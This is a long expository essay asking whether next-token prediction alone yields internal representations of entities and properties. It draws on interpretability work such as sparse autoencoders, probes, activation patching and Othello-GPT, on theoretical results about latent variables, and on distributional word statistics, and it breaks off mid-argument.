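# Can next-token prediction alone produce internal representations of entities and properties?

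## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Engineers produce one mainly by next-token prediction. They run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows each stretch. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all begin this way. Researchers have found internal states in these networks that respond to particular people, places and things, but they disagree about why those states are there and what to call them.

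A language model can encounter the Golden Gate Bridge in several forms. One document names it in English, another uses the Japanese name, ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ, and a travel article describes the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay without naming it. Some models also accept photographs, which reach the network as numbers computed from pixels. Anyone who knows the bridge recognises it in all four inputs, but on the surface they have almost nothing in common. The two names share no characters, and the description shares only the word "bridge" with the English name. Yet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds across languages and to images. Why would a model that predicts tokens treat these inputs as the same thing?

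In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask how a system trained solely on next-token prediction could come to track entities and properties across varied inputs. An entity is a particular thing that text can be about, such as a person, a city or a bridge, and a property is something true of it, such as its colour or the year it opened. To answer the question, we need to know what the training consists of and how to tell what a network represents, and we need to decide what "solely" rules out.

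### What training supplies

Let the training text be a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the average loss is the mean over all positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so a lower average loss means a higher probability for the entire training corpus.

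Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "San Francisco's orange bridge opened in 1937", and for simplicity that the year is a single token. After processing the text up to "in", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then supplies one piece of information, that the next token was "1937". If the model gave that token a probability of 2 percent, the loss at that position is about 3.9. Gradient descent works out how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

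The network is given no labels indicating that the opening words refer to a structure in California, that "Golden Gate Bridge" in another document refers to the same structure, that 1937 is a year, or that the sentence is true. The text itself supplies the correct next token, which is why course slides from Vassar College (2025) describe the training as self-supervised. Some sentences in a corpus do equate names. For example, an encyclopedia entry may give the bridge's Japanese name right after the English one. But the network is trained to predict the tokens in such a sentence like any others, and nothing marks the sentence as a definition.

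The loss also falls whenever a regularity improves prediction, whatever kind of regularity it is. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives examples of what a model could learn by predicting the last word of a sentence. Predicting "Virginia Woolf" after a mention of the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about a person. Predicting "he" after "The professor said that" requires only an association between professors and male pronouns. Both predictions lower the loss, and the formula has no term that favours the fact over the association.

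The next-token prediction loss depends on the network only through its output probabilities. Two networks that assign identical probabilities throughout the corpus get identical losses, even if one represents a bridge with a single internal state and the other uses a thousand unconnected rules. So we can't tell from a low loss alone whether a model represents entities.

### One token through a transformer

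Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer. The generative ones mostly use its decoder-only form, in which each position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Following the token "bridge" in the sentence above helps show how this works.

The model first looks up the token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) per vocabulary item. At this stage, "bridge" has the same vector whether the text is about San Francisco, dentistry or a card game. Some models also add information about the token's position in the sequence.

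That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h$ is the stream, the first addition comes from attention and the second from a feed-forward network, also called an MLP layer.

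Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the stream at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It compares them and turns the results into weights:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

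Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the current stream. For "bridge", some head may put most of its weight on "Francisco" and "orange". The stream at "bridge" then carries information from those words, so it differs from the stream at "bridge" in a sentence about Brooklyn. If "in San Francisco" came after "bridge", the model could only combine them at a later position.

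The MLP layer works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes its output as $g(hW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that typically suppresses low values. One can think of the layer as a large set of pattern detectors, in which each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern to compare with the stream and the corresponding row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a vector that the layer adds in proportion to the match. A layer could, for instance, respond to a bridge, San Francisco and the colour orange together by adding a vector that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" also evokes. Whether trained models do this is an empirical question.

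After the last layer, the model rescales the stream, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide rule that attention uses. At the position of "bridge", those probabilities are for the next word. The model predicts the year two positions later, at "in", where attention heads can fetch whatever the stream at "bridge" has accumulated. An early position can therefore hold information that is useful later in the sentence, although the architecture reserves no slot for entities.

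### Features, probes, autoencoders and interventions

The word "feature" has no agreed definition, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. Here it means a direction or unit in a model's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) that responds to one identifiable thing. The emphasis on directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation vector extends along that direction. A related hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between the features.

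If that is right, looking for a single neuron that represents the bridge is usually a mistake. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features they extracted with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature.

One way to search for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher might collect the activations at the last token of many mentions of landmarks, label each with the landmark's country, train the probe on some of the landmarks and test it on the rest. This method can find only the properties that researchers choose to label. Success shows that the activations contain information about the country in a form the probe can decode, but that information might be a by-product that the model's later layers don't use. A powerful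 enough probe might also compute the country from traces of the original words, which is a reason to prefer simple linear probes.

Sparse autoencoders dispense with the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that splits each activation vector into many features of which only a few are active at once. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the autoencoder approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

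$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0$ is the strength with which it is active. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The team applied this method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

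An autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations but does not label them. To label one, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can have another model rate how well a proposed description fits. For a handful of features chosen because they were easy to interpret, strong activations fitted the descriptions well and weak ones less so. But the autoencoders' reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. Beckmann and Queloz also note a concern in the literature that some extracted features may be statistical artefacts, or may split and merge the model's own features in misleading ways. Because autoencoders are built to favour sparsity, they may also make a feature for one entity look tidier than the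 model's own representation of it.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing how the output changes. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and also to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. These observations show only that the feature responds to errors in code. The researchers then held the feature at three times its maximum value while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an invented error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

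A gentler technique, activation patching, runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. If $u$ is a direction of unit length that supposedly encodes which bridge the text is about, $h$ is the activation on a text about the Golden Gate Bridge and $h'$ the activation on a text about the Brooklyn Bridge, the patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h' \cdot u)\,u.$$

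Only the component along $u$ changes. If the model now completes "opened in" with 1883 (Brooklyn's year) instead of 1937, that component controlled the answer.

Interventions can mislead as well. Holding a feature at three times its maximum puts the network in a state that never occurred in the texts used to measure that maximum, so the effect may differ from what the feature ordinarily does. Ferrando and colleagues raise the same concern about replacing activations with zeros or noise. They also describe self-repair, where later components compensate for the damage, so that a part the model relies on can look unimportant. Patching with values from real inputs largely avoids putting the network in unusual states, so it gives stronger evidence where it is available.

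### What "alone" can mean

People who ask whether next-token prediction alone produces representations of entities may have quite different things in mind.

Some people use "alone" to mean that no other stage of training followed. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual sequence, in which pretraining on next-token prediction produces a base model. Developers then train that model further on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning). They adjust its behaviour again in a stage called alignment, which often uses reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own responses. In this sense of "alone", the question is about the representations inside a base model.

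Others use "alone" to mean that the network received only text. A base model may not meet this condition, because developers can include images in pretraining. This sense matters most for the photograph of the bridge, because if a network trained on captioned pictures responds similarly to the photograph and the name, the captions are an obvious explanation.

The most demanding sense of "alone" excludes help from the architecture, from the optimiser (the procedure that converts gradients into changes of the weights) and from the make-up of the data. No model could literally meet this standard, because a loss formula trains nothing without a network, an update rule and a corpus. Researchers can instead ask how much each component contributes. They can keep the objective and change the architecture, or keep both and remove every page that puts English and Japanese side by side, then check which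 representations remain. If a feature shared by the two languages disappeared when those pages were removed, much of the sharing would be due to the data, whatever the objective contributed.

Production models, the ones companies offer to the public, do badly on the first two counts. Templeton and colleagues studied the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet, not its base model, though they say their method also works on the base model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with the models in 2024, describes pretraining through "methods like word prediction", followed by training on human feedback and reinforcement learning guided by written principles. The models also accept images, so they must have learned from images at some stage. Current practice is similar. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, takes text and image inputs and "underwent substantial post-training".

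A feature in such a model could have formed during pretraining or a later stage, and we can't tell which by examining only the finished model. It seems unlikely that instruction tuning created a feature for a particular bridge, since tuning generally involves far less text than pretraining. But that is an inference about the model's history, and studying a text-only base model would make it unnecessary. Even a base model wouldn't settle the question in the demanding sense of "alone", because it also depends on an architecture, an optimiser and a corpus.

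### Representing, understanding, referring

To represent an entity, in the sense used here, a model needs an internal state that meets three conditions. The state must arise across different ways of referring to the entity, including names, aliases, descriptions and translations, so a state that responds only to a bridge's English name detects just that phrase. It must not respond in the same way to other entities, so a state that responds to every famous landmark does not represent a particular bridge. It must also affect the model's output. Each condition can be measured, and each can hold to a degree.

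Saying that a model understands something goes further than saying it has internal representations of it. Beckmann and Queloz count having such features as a basic form of understanding, which they call conceptual understanding. Their next level is grasping facts about the world, and the highest is grasping principles that unify those facts. They also hold that all three levels are radically different from human understanding. Other people will want to avoid the word entirely, and they can do so while accepting all the same measurements, just as someone can accept that a library catalogue keeps a dozen spellings of Tolstoy's name under one record without thinking that it understands Tolstoy.

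The catalogue also illustrates reference. Its record is about Tolstoy because librarians who know of him set it up that way. No one set up the features in a language model, which raises the question of what would make one of them about a steel structure in California rather than only about how people write. Whether text alone could do this has long been disputed. A model could meet all the conditions for representing an entity while that dispute remained unresolved.

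There are three main views about what next-token prediction contributes. On the first, the wording of a text depends on which entity it is about, so a model must keep track of the entity to predict the text very well. On the second, counts of which words occur near each other already contain most of the structure, and a network trained on prediction learns this structure without needing a model of the world. On the third, prediction produces patterns over word forms, and researchers who find entities in those patterns are attributing to the network something it does not have.

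## The case that predicting text forces a model to represent entities

The words people choose depend on what they are writing about. Someone describing the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to write "orange", "1937" or "San Francisco", while someone describing the Brooklyn Bridge will use other words. A model will predict the later words in such a text better if it works out from the earlier ones which bridge the writer means. Proponents of this argument conclude that a good enough predictor must keep track of entities, even though nothing in its training labels them.

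In statistical terms the entity is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that shapes the text. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ the next token and $z$ the entity, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

When a text could be about several entities, the best prediction of the next word is an average of the predictions for each entity, weighted by the probability that the text is about that entity. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about the Golden Gate Bridge or the Brooklyn Bridge, and it reaches the words "the colour of the bridge is". If the next word is "orange" with probability 0.9 for the Golden Gate Bridge and 0.1 for the Brooklyn Bridge, the best prediction for "orange" is 0.5. If the text has already mentioned San Francisco, nearly all the weight moves to the Golden Gate Bridge and the best prediction rises to about 0.9.

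A model could get the left-hand side of this equation right without computing the right-hand side, for instance by looking up each context in an impossibly large table of continuations. So the argument has to establish how much confusing two entities worsens a model's predictions, and then whether avoiding those errors requires anything like a single representation of each entity.

### What it costs to confuse two entities

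Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calculates the loss exactly for an idealised predictor. He starts with a finite set of world states, each of which determines how text continues in any context. An encoding gives every state a code and may give several states the same one. A decoder then predicts the next token from the code and the context, without seeing the state itself. For an encoding $e$, the lowest average loss that any decoder can reach is

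$$L^*(e) = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the next token $Y$ given the context $C$ and the world state $W$. It is irreducible because writers are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly what they are writing about. In the second term, $\pi_x$ is the probability that the state has code $x$, and $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of all the states with that code. When several states share a code, the decoder minimizes its loss by predicting the average of their distributions, and the divergence measures how far, on average, each state's distribution is from that prediction. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the excess loss vanishes if and only if the encoding gives different codes to states with different next-token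 distributions in the contexts of the training text.

For example, suppose the two bridges are equally likely and share a code, and the only alternative to "orange" is "grey". The decoder has to predict "orange" with probability 0.5 in both cases, so its average loss is 1 bit. If the code distinguished the bridges, the average loss would be 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Sharing a code therefore adds 0.53 bits, or 0.37 in the natural-logarithm units of the training loss, which more than doubles the loss at this position.

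Averaged over a whole corpus, though, confusing the two bridges can increase the loss very little. If one token in a million belongs to a text about either bridge, and one in a hundred of those tokens depends on which bridge it is, the confusion adds about five billionths of a bit per token. An ideal predictor would still distinguish the bridges, but a real network has limited capacity and training, and may never learn to do so.

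To model limited room, Dalla Riva adds a charge of $\beta$ for every bit of entropy in the code. Splitting one code into two then pays only if

$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{JS}] > \beta\, h(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the original code's probability that goes to the first of the new codes and $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of that division. For two equally likely bridges $h$ is 1 bit, so if one context in a hundred tells them apart, keeping them separate pays as long as $\beta$ is below 0.0053. The rarity of the bridges themselves drops out of this comparison, because a rare entity also adds little entropy to the code. Weights probably offer no such discount, since a network presumably needs about as many of them to store the colour of an obscure bridge as that of a famous one. That is a reason to expect networks to confuse obscure entities first.

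The data also determine which distinctions a model has to represent. If no context in the corpus distinguishes two entities, an encoding can merge them without making predictions worse. Dalla Riva demonstrated this with brackets in Lisp, a programming language. He trained small transformers on Lisp code and measured how much better they predicted correctly bracketed code than code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained on code without brackets showed no difference (a score of −0.002). The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. All the models were trained on next-token prediction, with no labels marking code as balanced.

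These results concern the target of training, which gradient descent may not reach. An "encoding" here is also defined by behaviour, specifically by which states the model's predictions distinguish. Dalla Riva treats hidden activations as only possible evidence of it. The theorem therefore doesn't show how a network stores these distinctions, and neither does a low loss.

### Why separating entities does not unite their names

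A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem gives no reason to treat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ as the same thing, though it does give a reason to keep the Golden Gate Bridge apart from the Brooklyn Bridge. The next token is almost always English after an English passage and Japanese after a Japanese one, so an encoding that merged the two passages would have a large excess loss. Dalla Riva's multilingual experiments used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The world states in these experiments are the languages themselves, so a good encoding had to preserve the difference between, say, English and French.

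A preference for simplicity doesn't close the gap, at least as Dalla Riva defines it. He proves that the simplest encoding without excess loss merges exactly those states that the training text never distinguishes, so it doesn't merge English and Japanese passages about a bridge, which are easy to distinguish. The argument needs a representation with parts, so that the two passages share the part for the bridge and differ in the part for the language. In his framework codes have no parts, so two states can only have the same code or different ones. A network with separate English and Japanese records for the bridge therefore meets his criterion as well as a network with one record and a marker for the language.

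Descriptions raise the same problem within one language. After "the orange suspension bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay", a writer may well give the bridge's name, but is unlikely to repeat it immediately after using it.

Unification therefore needs a second step, and one candidate is the saving in storage. Suppose a network has to learn 50 properties of each of 1,000 entities in 10 languages. If it keeps separate records for each language, it needs 1,000 × 50 × 10 = 500,000 associations. If it stores each fact once, it needs 50,000 associations for the facts, plus 3,000 entries per language, 1,000 for the names of the entities and 2,000 for words such as "orange" that express their properties. The ten languages add 30,000 entries, for a total of 80,000, less than a sixth of 500,000. An eleventh language would add 3,000 entries with shared facts, compared with 50,000 without them.

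But sharing doesn't always save space. With a single language, it takes 53,000 associations, compared with 50,000 for direct storage. If each entity had one property instead of 50, ten separate sets of facts would take 10,000 associations, and the shared scheme would need that many for the entity names alone. On this reasoning, we should expect shared storage for entities that the corpus covers at length in several languages, and perhaps separate storage for those it barely mentions.

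Needing fewer associations is also an advantage only if something limits or discourages storing them. The next-token loss does not penalise storage, so a network with room for all 500,000 associations can store every one without increasing its loss. The pressure to store fewer must come from the limited number of weights or from a tendency of the optimiser to find compact solutions, so this part of the argument relies on more than the objective.

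The other candidate for the second step is transfer, which means learning a fact in one form and using it in another. Suppose many English documents give the opening year of a small Californian bridge, and the year then appears in a Japanese document for the first time. A network with a shared record can predict the year at the first attempt, while a network with separate records for each language has to guess. Each update in gradient descent only reduces the loss on the current batch of text, so the prospect of later transfer doesn't affect it. However, weights that serve both languages receive updates from both, so they may improve faster than weights that serve only one. Researchers have trained small models on controlled mixtures to study whether this is enough to make training merge two languages.

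### What accurate prediction would guarantee

A theorem about the representation itself would be more useful here than one about behaviour. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer one. They assume that text comes from a set of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, which may depend on one another in any way. The concepts produce both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, and once the concepts are fixed, the context provides no further information about $y$. If $c$ is a full combination of concept values, this gives

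$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

A language model computes the same probability from the dot product of two vectors: its final-layer vector $f(x)$ for the context and the unembedding vector for the token. Liu and colleagues equate the two expressions, take logarithms and derive

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b.$$

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts, given the context. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all contexts, so if two contexts differ in only one concept, their vectors differ along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why linear probes can find concepts in activations, and why adding a direction to an activation can change what the model writes.

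The result holds under several assumptions, which the paper describes as mild. The model's predictions must have converged to the true probabilities. The unembedding vectors must be varied enough to span the whole representation space. The context and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. There must also be a set of reference tokens that have little effect on the probabilities of the concepts, either alone or together with the context. This last requirement conflicts with the purpose of the theorem, because $A$ is made from the shifts that individual tokens cause. If those shifts are small, so is the part of the formula that ties the representation to the concepts.

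Some of the other assumptions are also stronger than they look. The next word depends heavily on the words just before it, so the "concepts" would have to include grammar and position in the phrase as well as subject matter. The number of combinations also grows so quickly that twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million. A model's vectors typically have thousands of dimensions, so in general nobody could recover the full list of probabilities from $f(x)$.

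If we accept the assumptions, the theorem goes some way towards unification. If the choice of bridge and the choice of language are separate concepts, and the evidence for one is independent of the evidence for the other, then changing the bridge moves the final vector in the same direction in English as in Japanese. This is because an English article about the Golden Gate Bridge has a tiny chance of switching to Japanese, and if it does, it will probably still be about the same bridge. A perfect predictor gets those tiny probabilities right, and they count fully in the theorem because it uses their logarithms.

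The training loss gives very unlikely tokens almost no weight. If a token has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion, the average loss at that position rises by less than a hundred-thousandth. Yet the log probability changes as much as if the probability had fallen from one half to one in two thousand. So a model can have a nearly perfect loss without the representation that the theorem derives from perfect predictions. The theorem also describes only the final layer, whereas Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge feature halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

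Liu and colleagues tested their account on simulated data and on existing language models. In the simulations, a linear classifier recovered the hidden concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, which left less doubt about the concepts. They tested the language models on 27 pairs of inputs, each differing in a single binary concept. For each pair, they compared the difference between the two representations with the direction of a linear classifier trained on the same representations. In the Llama 2 and Pythia model families, each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference and much less with the others, as the theory predicts. The weak alignment with other concepts is more informative than the alignment with its own, which is unsurprising because the classifier and the difference come from the same examples. However, 27 binary contrasts are a small sample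 of what people write about.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, makes weaker assumptions about where text comes from and proves bounds that allow for imperfect prediction. They concern the embedding vectors of individual tokens. For two tokens, let $\Gamma$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the contexts in which they occur, which is 0 if they occur in exactly the same contexts and 1 if they never share one. Let $D$ be the squared distance between their embeddings, $\epsilon$ the prediction error and $p_{\min}$ the frequency of the rarer token. Then

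$$\sqrt{\Gamma} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-kD}} + \sqrt{\epsilon / p_{\min}},$$

where $k$ depends on the regularity of the model. A similar bound holds in the other direction. Together they mean that when prediction is accurate and both tokens are common, distances between embeddings reflect how differently people use the tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, though the model never saw the groups.

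The guarantee does not hold for sufficiently rare tokens. With a prediction error of 0.0001, a token that makes up 1 percent of the text has a margin of 0.1. If it makes up 0.01 percent, the margin is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Many names of people and places are rarer than that, and a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" usually takes several tokens anyway. Translations such as the English "bridge" and the Japanese 橋 hardly ever follow the same text, so $\Gamma$ is close to 1, and the bound forces their embeddings apart if both words are common enough. A model can still represent the two words similarly in its intermediate layers, but these bounds give no reason to expect it.

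Wang also derives guarantees for tasks other than prediction. For example, the error of a linear probe splits into a part inherited from pretraining and a part due to the limited number of labelled examples. So if the pretrained representation suits a property, a modest number of labels can be enough to read out that property. However, Wang points out that prediction alone generally determines a representation only up to an equivalence class, since different internal coordinates can produce the same predictions. To favour some of these coordinates over others, Wang restricts the architecture to a network that applies the same block repeatedly.

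### Othello and other small worlds

Researchers can test the argument more directly by training a network on sequences from an artificial world whose state they know at every step. The first experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move can flip the opponent's discs. A game becomes a sequence of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player put a disc. Which moves are legal depends on the arrangement of discs on the board, which the tokens never describe.

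Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style transformer to predict the next move in sequences of Othello moves. They then trained nonlinear probes on its activations and could read off the state of the board. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using the information. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes also work if each disc is labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

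The model, known as Othello-GPT, supports the first part of the argument well, because a network given only the moves tracked the hidden state that constrains them. It is weaker evidence for unification. In Othello, two different orders of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and from then on the legal continuations are identical. A perfect predictor can merge the two histories without predicting any worse, and merging them saves space. Languages lack this property, since an English and a Japanese article about the same bridge never reach a point where their continuations are identical.

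Another line of work considers predictors that are uncertain about the hidden state. Such a predictor should keep a belief state, a probability for each possibility, and update it with each new token. In the example of the two bridges, the belief starts at 50/50. If the next word is "orange", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the Golden Gate Bridge to 0.9, and predictions about the opening year should shift accordingly. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state changes at each step and influences the next symbol. One can calculate the correct belief after any such sequence. They found that a linear map could recover these beliefs from the residual stream, including the geometric arrangement of the possible beliefs.

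*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a spatial world whose probabilities are known exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, takes 20 random steps up, down, left or right, and has to finish at a given point. The network is given up to eight steps and predicts the next one. Predicting the walker's entire future requires its position and the time, but predicting the next step often requires less information. In one version, obstacles mean the walker can only move up or down at three different positions. The probabilities of these moves are equal at all three, although the longer-term futures differ.

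The transformers in this experiment reached the lowest possible loss. After the first attention block, a linear probe could read coordinates of the walker's position and the time from the activations. These activations were very similar across versions of the task, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97. Later layers turned them into the probabilities of the next step, which differed between versions. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a single state forward, reached the same loss with the same objective and data. They also had to keep track of the walker, but they didn't form a separate stage that represented its position explicitly, so this difference must come from the architecture.

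### Features that the next token does not need

The grid walkers raise a puzzle that also applies to text. In "San Francisco's orange bridge opened in 1937", the bridge's identity helps predict the year but barely helps predict "opened", the word right after "bridge". Why would training put that information into the activations at "bridge", when the model could use all the earlier words again once it reaches "in"?

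Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by splitting up the training signal. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token doesn't compute it. For any layer and position, they prove that the gradient of the loss is the sum of three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

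The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, because later positions can attend to the current one. When the model gets "1937" wrong, the gradient flows back through attention to the activations at "bridge" and changes the weights that produced them. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a different sentence makes the bridge's identity useful immediately, as in "the colour of the bridge is", the weights trained to identify the bridge there will also run in sentences where its identity is not yet useful.

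Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks to see what each part contributes. In one task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens were most frequent in the first half. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the first half, since it is random. The researchers blocked pre-caching by stopping gradients from later losses at the attention step, and blocked sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. Probes had the most trouble finding the most frequent token in the first half when both were blocked, and restoring either one improved the result. In a harder task, the model has to find which token most often followed the letter A. This takes two consecutive attention steps, and the first is useful only to the second. Models without pre-caching couldn't learn this task.

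They then applied the method to Othello. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The team trained a model, used linear probes to find the direction that represents each square, and retrained the model from the same starting point on the same data. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of the square. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for each part's total contribution over training.

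| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the signal comes from shared weights and a smaller amount from pre-caching. The total is much smaller than for squares that do affect the next move, and probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately.

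This helps explain a later finding about Othello-GPT. According to Rofin and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 that the model's representation of the board is fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves. The squares that differ between such boards receive no direct training signal at that point in the game. If the same holds for text, a bridge's colour, which writers often mention right after the bridge, should be easier to read from a model's activations than the birthplace of the bridge's chief engineer.

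## The case that word statistics already contain the structure

Writers mention January near February more often than near July, and Paris near Lyon more often than near Lima. A table of how often each pair of words appears together would therefore roughly reflect the order of the months and the relative locations of cities, even if its compiler knew nothing about either. If training on prediction amounts to compressing such a table, the network will contain the same structure. People who take this view accept that next-token prediction produces an orderly geometry of months, years and places, but deny that we need a model of the world to explain it.

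The idea is much older than neural language models. Linguists call it the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

### Compressing a table of word pairs

One builds the table by sliding a window of perhaps 16 words along a corpus and counting which words appear in it together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the frequencies of the two words. If the words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The pointwise mutual information, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, measures how far the pair departs from independence. It is 0 for unrelated words, about 0.69 for words that appear together twice as often as expected by chance, and negative for words that appear together less often than expected.

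A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word is in. The skip-gram version of word2vec, the best-known method, reads through text and adjusts the vectors so that words that appear together get a high dot product and randomly paired words get a low one. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that this procedure, which never builds a table, approximates the table of pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant, as a product of two smaller tables. One holds the word vectors, and the other holds a second set of vectors for words in their role as context. For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the full table has 625 million entries, while the two smaller tables have 25 million each if the vectors have length 1,000. The smaller tables can't preserve most of the detail, so the best approximation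 keeps the patterns that run through large parts of the full table.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this to predict what shape the vectors will take. They work with a close relative of pointwise mutual information that always stays between −2 and 2:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

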